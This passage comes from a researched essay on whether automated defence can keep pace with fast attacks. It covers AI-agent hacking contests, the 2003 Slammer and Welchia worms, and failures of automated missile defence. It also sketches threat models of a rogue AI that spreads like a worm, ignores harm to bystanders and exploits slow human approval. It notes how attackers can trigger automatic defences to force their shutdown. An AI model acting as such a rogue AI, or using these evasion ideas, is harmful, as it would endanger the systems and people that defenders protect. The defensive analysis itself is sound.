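Language models have since made such systems far more flexible. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents were better at attack or defence. They ran 23 contests of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking exercises. In each contest, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and one to attack the other team's. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

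The 23 contests gave 46 results for each role. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 cases (54.3%), while attackers gained initial access, meaning any working foothold on the opposing machine, in 13 (28.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193), so the defenders' lead was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

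Patching one flaw is a weak standard for success, because the machine may have others and the patch may break something. Balassone and colleagues therefore applied two stricter definitions.

| Measure | Successes out of 46 | Rate | p-value against initial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patches a flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps full service | 11 | 23.9% | 0.8127 |
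| Defender also keeps every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.2057 |

The availability requirement alone removed 14 of the 25 successes. Defenders often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login, and interrupted the service. Patching itself seems to have carried a risk. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 11 (44%) kept full availability, compared with 14 of the 21 (67%) that patched nothing. With so few contests, that difference could easily be due to chance, and intruders may have caused some of the interruptions.

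The defenders' success rate fell below the attackers' on both stricter measures, but neither gap was statistically significant. The data do not establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Either side could have a worthwhile advantage. The 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) runs from attackers being 13.6 percentage points behind to 22.3 points ahead when defenders had to patch and keep full service, and from 3.6 points behind to 29.7 ahead when they also had to keep every intruder out.

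The test also became stricter only for defenders, while attackers still needed just a foothold. Attackers captured the flag that marked control of an ordinary user account in 6 of 46 cases (13%), and the flag for full control of the machine in one (2.2%). The 15.2% rate of complete defence is therefore well below the 28.3% rate at which attackers gained a foothold, but well above the rate at which they took full control.

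A defender also had to patch something to count as successful. In 18 cases a team kept full availability and let no intruder in, but in 11 of those the team had patched nothing. These teams were probably lucky in their opponents, so it is fair not to credit them with skill. Counting every case in which the machine was unharmed, with or without a patch, gives 39%.

The attackers also had rules, which forbade them to knock services offline or destroy systems. A rogue AI might do either whenever it was useful. Defenders started with administrator access to their machine, while attackers had only the opponent's network address. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more, since a full takeover takes several steps. The contests were not fully automated, because people sometimes had to redirect agents that had lost their way.

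Alias Robotics, the company behind the tested system, took part in the study and supplied its first two authors. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt that system, also called Cybersecurity AI. These ties do not make the figures wrong, and the paper publishes the result of every match, but they are a reason to be careful with summaries. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a later paper from the company, cites the study as evidence that AI defenders "out-patch attackers" and does not mention at that point that the lead disappeared under the stricter definitions.

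### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, had no attackers. In the final, in August 2025, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in widely used open-source software and writing patches for them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws.

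Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the widely quoted cost of about $152 per task is for successful tasks of any kind, including proving that a flaw exists or judging somebody else's bug report, not only patching. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that received patches, though the money also paid for the other tasks. The same slides show that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java software. The systems also found six real flaws in C software but patched none of them.

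A patch had to fix the flaw without breaking the software, so a version of the availability rule remained. But the organisers penalised mistakes lightly. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that an immediate patch earned 6 points and a last-minute one 3, while a team with half its submissions correct lost only 6% of its score on that challenge. This encouraged quick attempts. A hospital using such a system might want to discourage them, because a wrong patch could interrupt care.

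Reliability mattered more than sophistication. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, although its system showed no activity after the third of seven phases. The system kept the points it already had but, unlike Mayhem, earned none for being idle. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Theori's system would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

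The final shows that machines can quickly write many useful patches when nobody is attacking them, but not how quickly organisations will install those patches. In health care, the average time to patch a flaw is 491 days, according to an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists' tools also found 83 vulnerabilities in real software during a follow-up programme ending in March 2026.

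### Newer models and human approval

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models might shift the balance either way. Researchers cannot simply repeat the 2025 study, because Hack The Box closed the platform in June of that year.

Mayoral-Vilches describes later tests by Alias Robotics. In one, a defender running on its owner's own hardware contained an attacker comparable to the leading AI models. In others, AI defenders protected a humanoid robot and a robotic lawnmower from attacks that fully compromised the same machines without a defender. These results are encouraging, but doing better than no defence is an easy standard to meet. They don't show how often a defender wins or how much it has to disrupt the machine to do so.

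The Cyber Grand Challenge, the 2025 study and the AI Cyber Challenge also leave out approval latency, the time a defender spends waiting for permission to act. DARPA's two finals barred people from helping. In the 2025 study people advised the agents, but defenders did not have to wait for permission before making a change. Organisers could easily test the effect of waiting by running the same contest with delays of zero, one and five minutes before each patch takes effect. A single five-minute wait would take up a third of a 15-minute match.

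Zhang and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how much labor careful checking takes. To judge how hard the planted flaws were, they had two simpler AI tools try to patch all 63, giving them an input that triggered each flaw. Using the AI cost about $341. Two reviewers then spent a total of two person-weeks checking by hand the patches that had passed the automated tests, and rejected some as wrong.

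## The internet worms of 2003

Checking a patch by hand can take days, but defenders may have only minutes to respond to code that copies itself. A computer worm is a program that breaks into a machine over a network, installs a copy of itself and uses that machine to look for others to infect, without human help. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread around the world before anyone could react. That August somebody released another worm, Welchia, which tried to repair the machines it broke into.

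### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Infections by Code Red, a worm that hit almost 360,000 machines in July 2001, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

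Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reports that the worm also disrupted two important systems at a nuclear power plant.

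Administrators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every susceptible machine long before the first filters went up. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself. They estimate that if it had gone quiet after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

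Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months before Slammer. Many organisations had not installed it, sometimes deliberately. In *Patch and Pray*, Frank Clark, who ran information technology for a group of six hospitals, told Berinato that his staff were "loath" to install such quick fixes and thought it safer to wait until the vendor had certified them in a larger update. Slammer knocked out the hospitals' network, and doctors went back to paper. Berinato adds that the network would have failed even if Clark had installed every patch he was supposed to.

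### How delay multiplies a threat

Epidemiologists have a simple model of growth like Slammer's, which Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, apply to worms:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and t is time. The contact rate, β, is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The term 1 − i, the fraction still uninfected, slows growth later on because a worm that picks targets at random increasingly hits machines it has already infected.

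Slammer's early growth fits the model fairly well. Each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second out of some 4.3 billion. Since 75,000 of those addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, each infected machine would find one about 0.07 times a second, which is the value of β. While i is small, the model predicts that the infected population doubles every (ln 2)/β, or about 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

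Solving the equation gives

i/(1 − i) = e^(β(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the moment at which the worm has infected half the machines. The left-hand side is the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, and it doubles at a constant rate all the way through. If d is the doubling time, a delay of T multiplies the ratio by 2^(T/d). While infections are rare, it multiplies the number of infected machines by almost the same amount.

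An unopposed minority that starts out outnumbered 99 to 1 therefore matches the majority in size after log₂ 99, or about 6.6, doublings. The table applies the rule to Slammer, Code Red and an imaginary threat that doubles once a week. The first four rows assume that each threat starts from one machine.

| | Slammer (8.5 seconds) | Code Red (37 minutes) | Imaginary threat (1 week) |
|---|---|---|---|
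| Growth during a 1-minute delay | 133 times | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Growth during a 1-hour delay | Runs out of targets | 3.1 times | 0.4% |
| Growth during a 1-day delay | Runs out of targets | Runs out of targets | 10% |
| Growth during a 30-day delay | Runs out of targets | Runs out of targets | About 20 times |
| Time from 1-to-99 to parity | 56 seconds | 4.1 hours | 46 days |

The harm done by waiting for approval thus depends almost entirely on the doubling time. A day spent consulting lawyers is far too long against Slammer but matters little against something that doubles weekly. A large majority also provides less time than one might expect. A minority outnumbered a million to one needs about 20 doublings to catch up, which takes under three minutes at Slammer's initial speed.

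Defenders can make a worm shrink if they clean up machines faster than it infects new ones. But in 2001, it took sixteen days for most vulnerable machines to be fixed against Code Red, and thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later. Repairs at that pace have little effect on a worm whose infections double in minutes.

Even without opposition, the rule holds only while a worm has enough targets and bandwidth. By simple doubling, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 2.3 minutes. It took longer partly because it was running out of targets and partly because its copies were competing for bandwidth. After about three minutes, they had saturated so much of the network that growth slowed. The rule also describes an average outbreak. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a worm like Code Red infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but up to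 80% once they allowed for lucky early hits.

The comparison with rogue AI is weakest when the AI needs money or hardware to grow. Slammer was 376 bytes long and ran on whatever machine it infected, at the owner's expense. A rogue AI that has to find powerful computers for each new copy might take weeks rather than seconds to double in number, which would leave time for humans to approve many of the defender's decisions. The rogue AI could still use a small, fast worm, even if it could not spread that way itself.

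### What automatic containment required

If people respond too slowly, the obvious remedy is to let machines act without human approval. *Internet Quarantine* tested how fast and how widespread an automatic defence would have to be. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making 10 infection attempts a second. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept the worm to no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

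They compared two ways of blocking traffic. Address blacklisting blocks everything from machines known to be infected. Content filtering recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. They first assumed that every uninfected machine took part in the blocking.

Blacklisting worked only if the system reacted within 20 minutes, because an infected machine making 10 random attempts a second takes about that long on average to find a victim. The system must blacklist each machine before then, including every machine that slips through. Content filtering allowed two hours, because one description of the worm is enough to stop every copy. It fails if the worm keeps changing its code, and in the extreme case it is no better than blacklisting.

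Faster worms left much less time. At 100 attempts a second, limiting infections to 10% meant reacting within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer was near that end of the range. By the doubling rule, it would have infected 10% of its eventual victims in about 110 seconds. It was late on a Friday evening in California, and defenders would have had to notice the worm, describe it and get filters running worldwide in that time.

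Coverage mattered as well as speed, because no real defence covers the whole internet. Moore and colleagues repeated the simulation with filters in only some networks, using a map of the internet from the day Code Red struck. With a two-hour reaction time, filters around the customer networks in 75% of the internet's administrative regions still let the original worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

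Even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 infection attempts a second, however fast they reacted. Their filters covered 99.7% of routes between networks and 98.9% of routes between individual machines, but the worm spread through the rest.

By a rough calculation, even this small gap would let the worm keep spreading. Without filters, the worm would double about every 90 seconds. If filters stopped 98.9% of its attempts at random, it would double about every 2.2 hours, or nearly eleven times a day. The gaps in the simulation were not random, so the figures differ, but filtering also slowed the worm there without stopping it. The extra hours help if people use them to install patches.

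Automatic blocking also needs a reliable alarm. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, report that the best worm detectors of the time raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. That may be tolerable if the response is a brief filter on unusual traffic, but not if it shuts down a hospital's network. Navies authorise some missile defence responses in advance, but the more damage a mistaken response could do, the more accurate the detector has to be.

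Some attacks could be too fast even for this. Granneman, in *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a 2004 paper by several of the researchers who had studied Slammer. They simulated a version of Slammer that already had a list of every vulnerable machine, and it infected 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Only passive defence could stop such a worm. A patch installed months earlier works equally well however fast the attack is.

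### Blaster and Welchia

Defenders had less warning in the summer of 2003. Dacey recounts that Microsoft published a patch for a critical Windows flaw on 16 July. Blaster, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared less than four weeks later, on 11 August. It reportedly infected more than 120,000 computers in its first 36 hours and could crash the machines it reached. The security company Symantec later counted over 572,000 infections, according to InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*.

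Welchia followed on 18 August. Without their owners' permission, it broke into computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster if it was there, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, described it the next day as an apparently misguided attempt to do good. Symantec rated its severity 4 out of 5 and warned that it made systems unstable.

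Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that it jammed the networks it was supposed to protect from Blaster. On the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, it brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Welchia did more damage there than Blaster because the Navy's antivirus software had recognised Blaster and kept it out, but did not yet recognise Welchia.

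The Navy was vulnerable because it was still testing the patch a month after its release. It had become careful after earlier patches proved faulty, and it was about to install this one when Welchia struck. Captain Chris Christopher said of this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." He thought installing the patch two days earlier would have made a real difference.

Other agencies had less of an excuse. The Department of Veterans Affairs had ordered its staff to install the patch as early as 16 July, but Welchia still found many unpatched machines. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a department official called its patch management "horrendous". The Internal Revenue Service had automated tools for testing and installing the patch but did not finish in time.

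Welchia's author may not have meant well. Weaver and Ellis write that the worm also opened a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to return. They think it installed the patch to avoid infecting a machine twice and to remove a rival worm that made infected machines unstable. If so, Welchia is a poor test of a well-meant repair, but its traffic would have caused the same trouble whatever the motive.

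### Arguments over self-spreading repairs

People had been proposing "good worms" for years before Welchia. Techdirt's *Up With Good Worms* (April 2003) summarises the usual argument that lazy or overwhelmed administrators rarely install patches, and that a worm could install them by force. Commenters on Schneier's *Benevolent Worms* (2008) argued that a repair worm using the same flaw as a malicious one reaches only machines that the malicious one could also reach. Owners who can protect themselves would keep both out, and the others would at least have a chance of getting the better one.

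Another commenter questioned whether owners should have a veto at all. Nobody may stop the fire department from putting out their fire, and an infected computer likewise endangers other people. Suing each careless owner would take too much effort, and disconnecting them from the internet would be harsher than patching their machine.

Schneier, a security expert, agrees that patching works badly but objects to forcing it on people. Good software distribution lets people choose what they want, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a record of what it installed. Adding these features to a worm would make it a better repair tool, but it would spread less well. Other commenters had practical reasons for wanting a choice. One kept a computer on old software to test a replacement, and another had lost two days rebuilding a system after voluntarily installing a patch.

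A repair worm can also do more harm than its rival. It uses more bandwidth and might restart a critical machine that the malicious worm would have left running. It can escape its intended network, for instance on a laptop that somebody takes elsewhere. Weaver and Ellis point out that a mistake in a worm's targeting can spread, unlike one in an ordinary security scan, which affects only the machines on the scan's list.

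A repair worm would probably also start too late to save many machines. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines and released an equally fast repair worm from one machine when the first had infected 0.01% of them. The repair worm typically saved less than 3%. The malicious worm already had 30 machines by then, and because both worms grew at the same rate, the ratio stayed roughly 30 to 1. The repair worm would therefore get 1/31 of the machines, or about 3%. Releasing both at once would save half the machines.

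The same reasoning shows when numbers help. Suppose the malicious worm starts from one machine and the defence starts from m machines after a delay of T. If both double every d seconds, the defence reaches a share of about

m/(m + 2^(T/d))

With 200 machines ready when the malicious worm has 30, the defence would reach about 87%. *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier, 2005) quotes simulations of a similar scheme in which 0.4% of computers are honeypots, decoys set up to attract attacks. The scheme would halt the attack after 5% of computers were infected in a network of 50,000, or 0.001% in a network of 200 million. These results assume that the decoys are already in place and that the fix works properly. Schneier singles out the second assumption as the problem.

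Being careful also slows a defender down. Welchia caused congestion because of a faulty search routine, which a better programmer could have avoided. But Weaver and Ellis note that a version of Slammer designed to respect other traffic would be considerably slower than one that ignored it. Attackers can also keep repair worms out. Many malicious programs patch the flaw they came in through, and machines infected by Slammer became immune to a second infection by the same route, so a repair worm that arrived late could not get into them.

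Laws against breaking into strangers' computers are another obstacle. One government's approval would not make the worm legal in other countries it spread to, and Weaver and Ellis warn that another state might treat serious damage as an act of war.

They recommend patch management instead, in which the owner agrees to install a small program that receives updates. This can be faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for machines, and it reaches only those that have the program. A defender would therefore gain little by acting without consent on a well-run network. Consensual patching also seems to have improved after Blaster. In *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, Culp told Congress on Microsoft's behalf that uptake of the patch for Sasser, a worm of 2004, was 300% higher than for the Blaster patch. He was defending his company's record, and a relative increase doesn't show how many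 machines remained unprotected.

Patch management does not protect computers that nobody maintains, and these computers are the best argument for acting without consent. One commenter on Schneier's post suggested a program that would only warn the owner, but a neglected machine may have nobody to read the warning. Courts have since approved removing malware from private computers in some cases, which lets defenders in those cases act without each owner's consent but under outside supervision.

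## Warships and missile batteries that fire without waiting for approval

A missile can reach a ship or a base within minutes of its launch, often before a crew can ask a senior officer what to do. Armed forces have therefore decided in advance what a crew or a machine may do without asking. Over decades of operating under such rules, some crews have failed to fire at an attacker and others have fired at somebody harmless.

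### Who decides, and when

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two firing modes (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer finds and classifies a target but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Specialists say the operator is "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

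Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to mistake for targets. Hawley's early studies found its automatic logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles are too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

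Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles close to a warship, has standby, manual and automatic settings. Aegis, the radar and weapons system on some larger American warships, tracks many targets at once, but in the 1980s people had to judge what kind of aircraft it was tracking.

People make many of the important decisions before a target appears. Commanders write the rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may fire. Engineers program the criteria the computer uses to classify something as a missile, and officers choose the mode. Once a target appears, a person with a veto has a minute or so to catch any mistake in these choices.

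### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq was practically an ally of the United States at the time, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the incident, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a redacted copy of his report. The rules of engagement did not prevent the ship from defending itself. They made captains responsible for protecting their ships and included a statement that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack". Intelligence messages that week had also warned of indiscriminate Iraqi attacks.

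The Stark's crew detected the fighter at 20:58. At 21:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the pilot a standard warning. The officer in charge of the ship's defence answered, "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and the crew did not notice. The pilot fired at about 21:07 and 21:08, and the first missile hit at 21:09.

The sailor who operated Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and not come back. In the last two minutes, an officer hurried to the weapons console and found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it. Phalanx stayed on standby throughout.

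Sharp blamed the ship's leadership. He concluded that the combat system could have defended the Stark "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* adds that the crew had reasons to be relaxed. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking an American warship, and the Navy did not want anyone to shoot down a friendly aircraft rashly. One operator had silenced the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him.

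Automation could have made up for the missing operator. The Naval Institute thinks the Phalanx gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. But the missiles arrived near the edge of the gun's field of fire, and the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests.

The crew also had milder options. Three days earlier, an Iraqi fighter had come within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz. Her crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so its weapons could fire at the plane, loaded a missile onto its launcher and armed the launcher for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. They could undo all of these steps, and the fighter never turned towards the Coontz.

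### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to emphasise that captains did not have to wait until somebody shot at them. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stresses that the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield shared with the military and flew straight towards the Vincennes. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

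The crew made at least two mistakes. One sailor identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, possibly because his equipment was still set to the area around the airfield and had picked up a signal from another aircraft. Others reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was climbing. Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire.

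Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome and put most of the blame on Iran. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It promised clearer displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

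Crowe was defending his own service, but his argument matters for automation. A computer reading its own radar would not have mistaken a climb for a descent, but it might still have fired if it had been instructed to attack any unidentified aircraft that took off from that airfield, kept approaching and did not answer warnings. The airliner's silence was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because Crowe himself thought its crew had not been monitoring the distress frequency.

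### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Friendly fire made up 18% of engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry listed the causes, which the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises:

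- Engineers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have used the much narrower threat from Iraq. An aircraft descending to land met the criteria.
- The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
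- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A separate US Central Command report, quoted by FlightGlobal, described the shooting as "perceived self-defence" within existing procedures and rules. This is consistent with the British board's account, because the crew obeyed the rules and the board thought those rules were too weak.

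Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. When radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

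The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed unreliable friend-or-foe equipment, poor information sharing between systems, and largely automatic operation, and called for more operator control. Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the machine naively, but he doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. The general who asked for his help had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

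| Incident | Deaths | Who or what decided | Probable effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | 37 | Nobody gave an order to fire | Might have stopped the missiles |
| Vincennes | 290 | The captain, using his crew's reports | Would have avoided the altitude error, but perhaps not the shooting |
| Tornado | 2 | The crew, trusting the computer's classification | No help, because the classification was wrong |
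| F/A-18 | 1 | The computer, after an ambiguous order | No help, because automatic mode turned the order into a launch |

Automation helps most when people are absent or misread good data. It does not help when the data or the instructions are bad, and neither does a person who simply approves the computer's conclusion.

### How certain a defender should be

Let p be the probability that a target is hostile. C_false is the cost of acting against a harmless target, and C_miss is the cost of leaving a hostile one alone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore better when

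p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest rough death tolls for Patriot errors. A missile that gets through could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If letting a missile through kills 1,000 people and a mistaken shot kills 10, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. On those numbers, a crew should fire even if the target is 98% likely to be harmless.

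Patriot easily met that standard against ballistic missiles, because nine of the ten targets that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were real. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, which mainly threatens the radar and the people near it. If letting a real missile through would kill ten people and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill two, the threshold rises to 2/12, or about 17%. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile in the war, so there was little reason to trust that kind of alarm. A defender should set a separate threshold for each kind of alarm.

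Rare threats create another difficulty. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and there were nine threatening missiles. To raise the probability of a missile from 9 in 41,000 to 1%, an alarm must be about 46 times as likely to go off for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. An alarm that caught every missile and only just met this standard would also go off for about 900 friendly flights. Under the formula, shooting down all 900, at ten deaths each, would be justified to stop nine missiles.

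No air force would accept that. After just two mistakes, the US Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that crews often have too little time to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. C_false should therefore include the risk that people lose trust in a defence and switch it off.

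The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which would probably have saved the Tornado. And it assumes that acting always stops the threat. If acting might fail, the damage it is expected to prevent should replace C_miss.

A rogue AI that does not care about bystanders can treat the harm from acting on a false alarm, C_false, as close to zero and act on the slightest suspicion. An aligned defender has to count that harm, but it can reduce it by choosing actions that do little damage if the alarm is false.

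### Reversible actions in cyber defence

Disconnecting a computer from the network is usually easy to undo, but erasing its only copy of some data is not. The table applies the formula to four responses, using invented costs.

| Response to a suspected intrusion | Cost if mistaken | Damage prevented if correct | Act if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the user log in again | $5 | $20,000 | 0.02% |
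| Disconnect a laptop | $500 | $80,000 | 0.6% |
| Erase a laptop that has no backup | $40,000 | $90,000 | 31% |
| Disconnect a hospital's records server | $200,000 | $800,000 | 20% |

Erasing the laptop prevents slightly more damage than disconnecting it but requires about 50 times as much certainty. A defender can disconnect the laptop at once, investigate, and erase it only if the suspicion proves correct. The crew of the Coontz took the same approach when they prepared their weapons and waited to see what the pilot did.

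The hospital server shows why reversibility is not enough. Staff can reconnect it in minutes, but they cannot undo the harm to a patient whose records were unavailable. How long the outage lasts and how important the machine is also matter.

OpenAI's new default of pausing after serious alerts follows the same logic. Pausing an evaluation for half an hour usually does little harm, so weak evidence can justify it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff seem to have required much stronger evidence.

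Some security specialists now recommend approving classes of such actions in advance. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs proposed this in Global Security Mag, in response to a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI may favour attackers. He would pre-approve low-risk, reversible actions, provided that each system has a clear owner, the checks give predictable results and staff have tested how to undo the change. People would still have to approve anything with broad or uncertain effects.

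Donald McFarlane of Xcape, another security company, welcomed the NCSC's framework for judging autonomous actions by their potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. Scope and criticality affect how much damage a mistake does, and recoverability affects how long the damage lasts. McFarlane wanted AI to gain more freedom gradually wherever people can limit and reverse its actions.

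These proposals fit the record of air defence, but Krell and McFarlane offered no measurements of how well the proposals work, and their industry sells this kind of product. Krell also argued that attackers have to restrain their AI because a mistake could get them arrested. That applies to human criminals but not to a rogue AI, which cannot go to prison, although it might still act carefully to avoid discovery.

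### Attackers who trigger the response on purpose

An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic response can trigger it deliberately. The attacker might fake signs of infection on a thousand healthy laptops so that the defender disconnects them all. If each mistaken disconnection cost $500, the total would be $500,000, and the attacker could choose the worst time for it to happen. A threshold based on ordinary false alarms underestimates this risk because the attacker controls how often the alarm goes off.

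Limiting automatic actions reduces the damage. If the system may disconnect only 20 laptops an hour without approval, an attacker can cause at most $10,000 of such losses an hour. But the attacker could use up the limit with false alarms and then begin the real attack, and a fast worm could infect far more than 20 machines while the defender waits for approval. The limit should depend on how fast the threat could spread and how much the disconnected machines matter. Defenders can also require two independent signs of an intrusion, including one that is hard to fake, though waiting for the second takes time.

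An attacker can also use false alarms to get people to turn a defence off. The Stark's operator silenced his alarm, and the Air Force restricted Patriot, without any enemy trying to make them do so. A patient attacker could cause a few embarrassing outages and wait for managers to bring back manual approval. Quick, well-rehearsed recovery makes this harder, because managers are less likely to abandon a system whose mistakes last only a few minutes. It offers less protection if the attacker takes over the defensive software and can block the recovery.

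## Project Glasswing and the slow repair of known flaws

A patch installed before an attack has no alarm for an attacker to trigger, but someone has to write it, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

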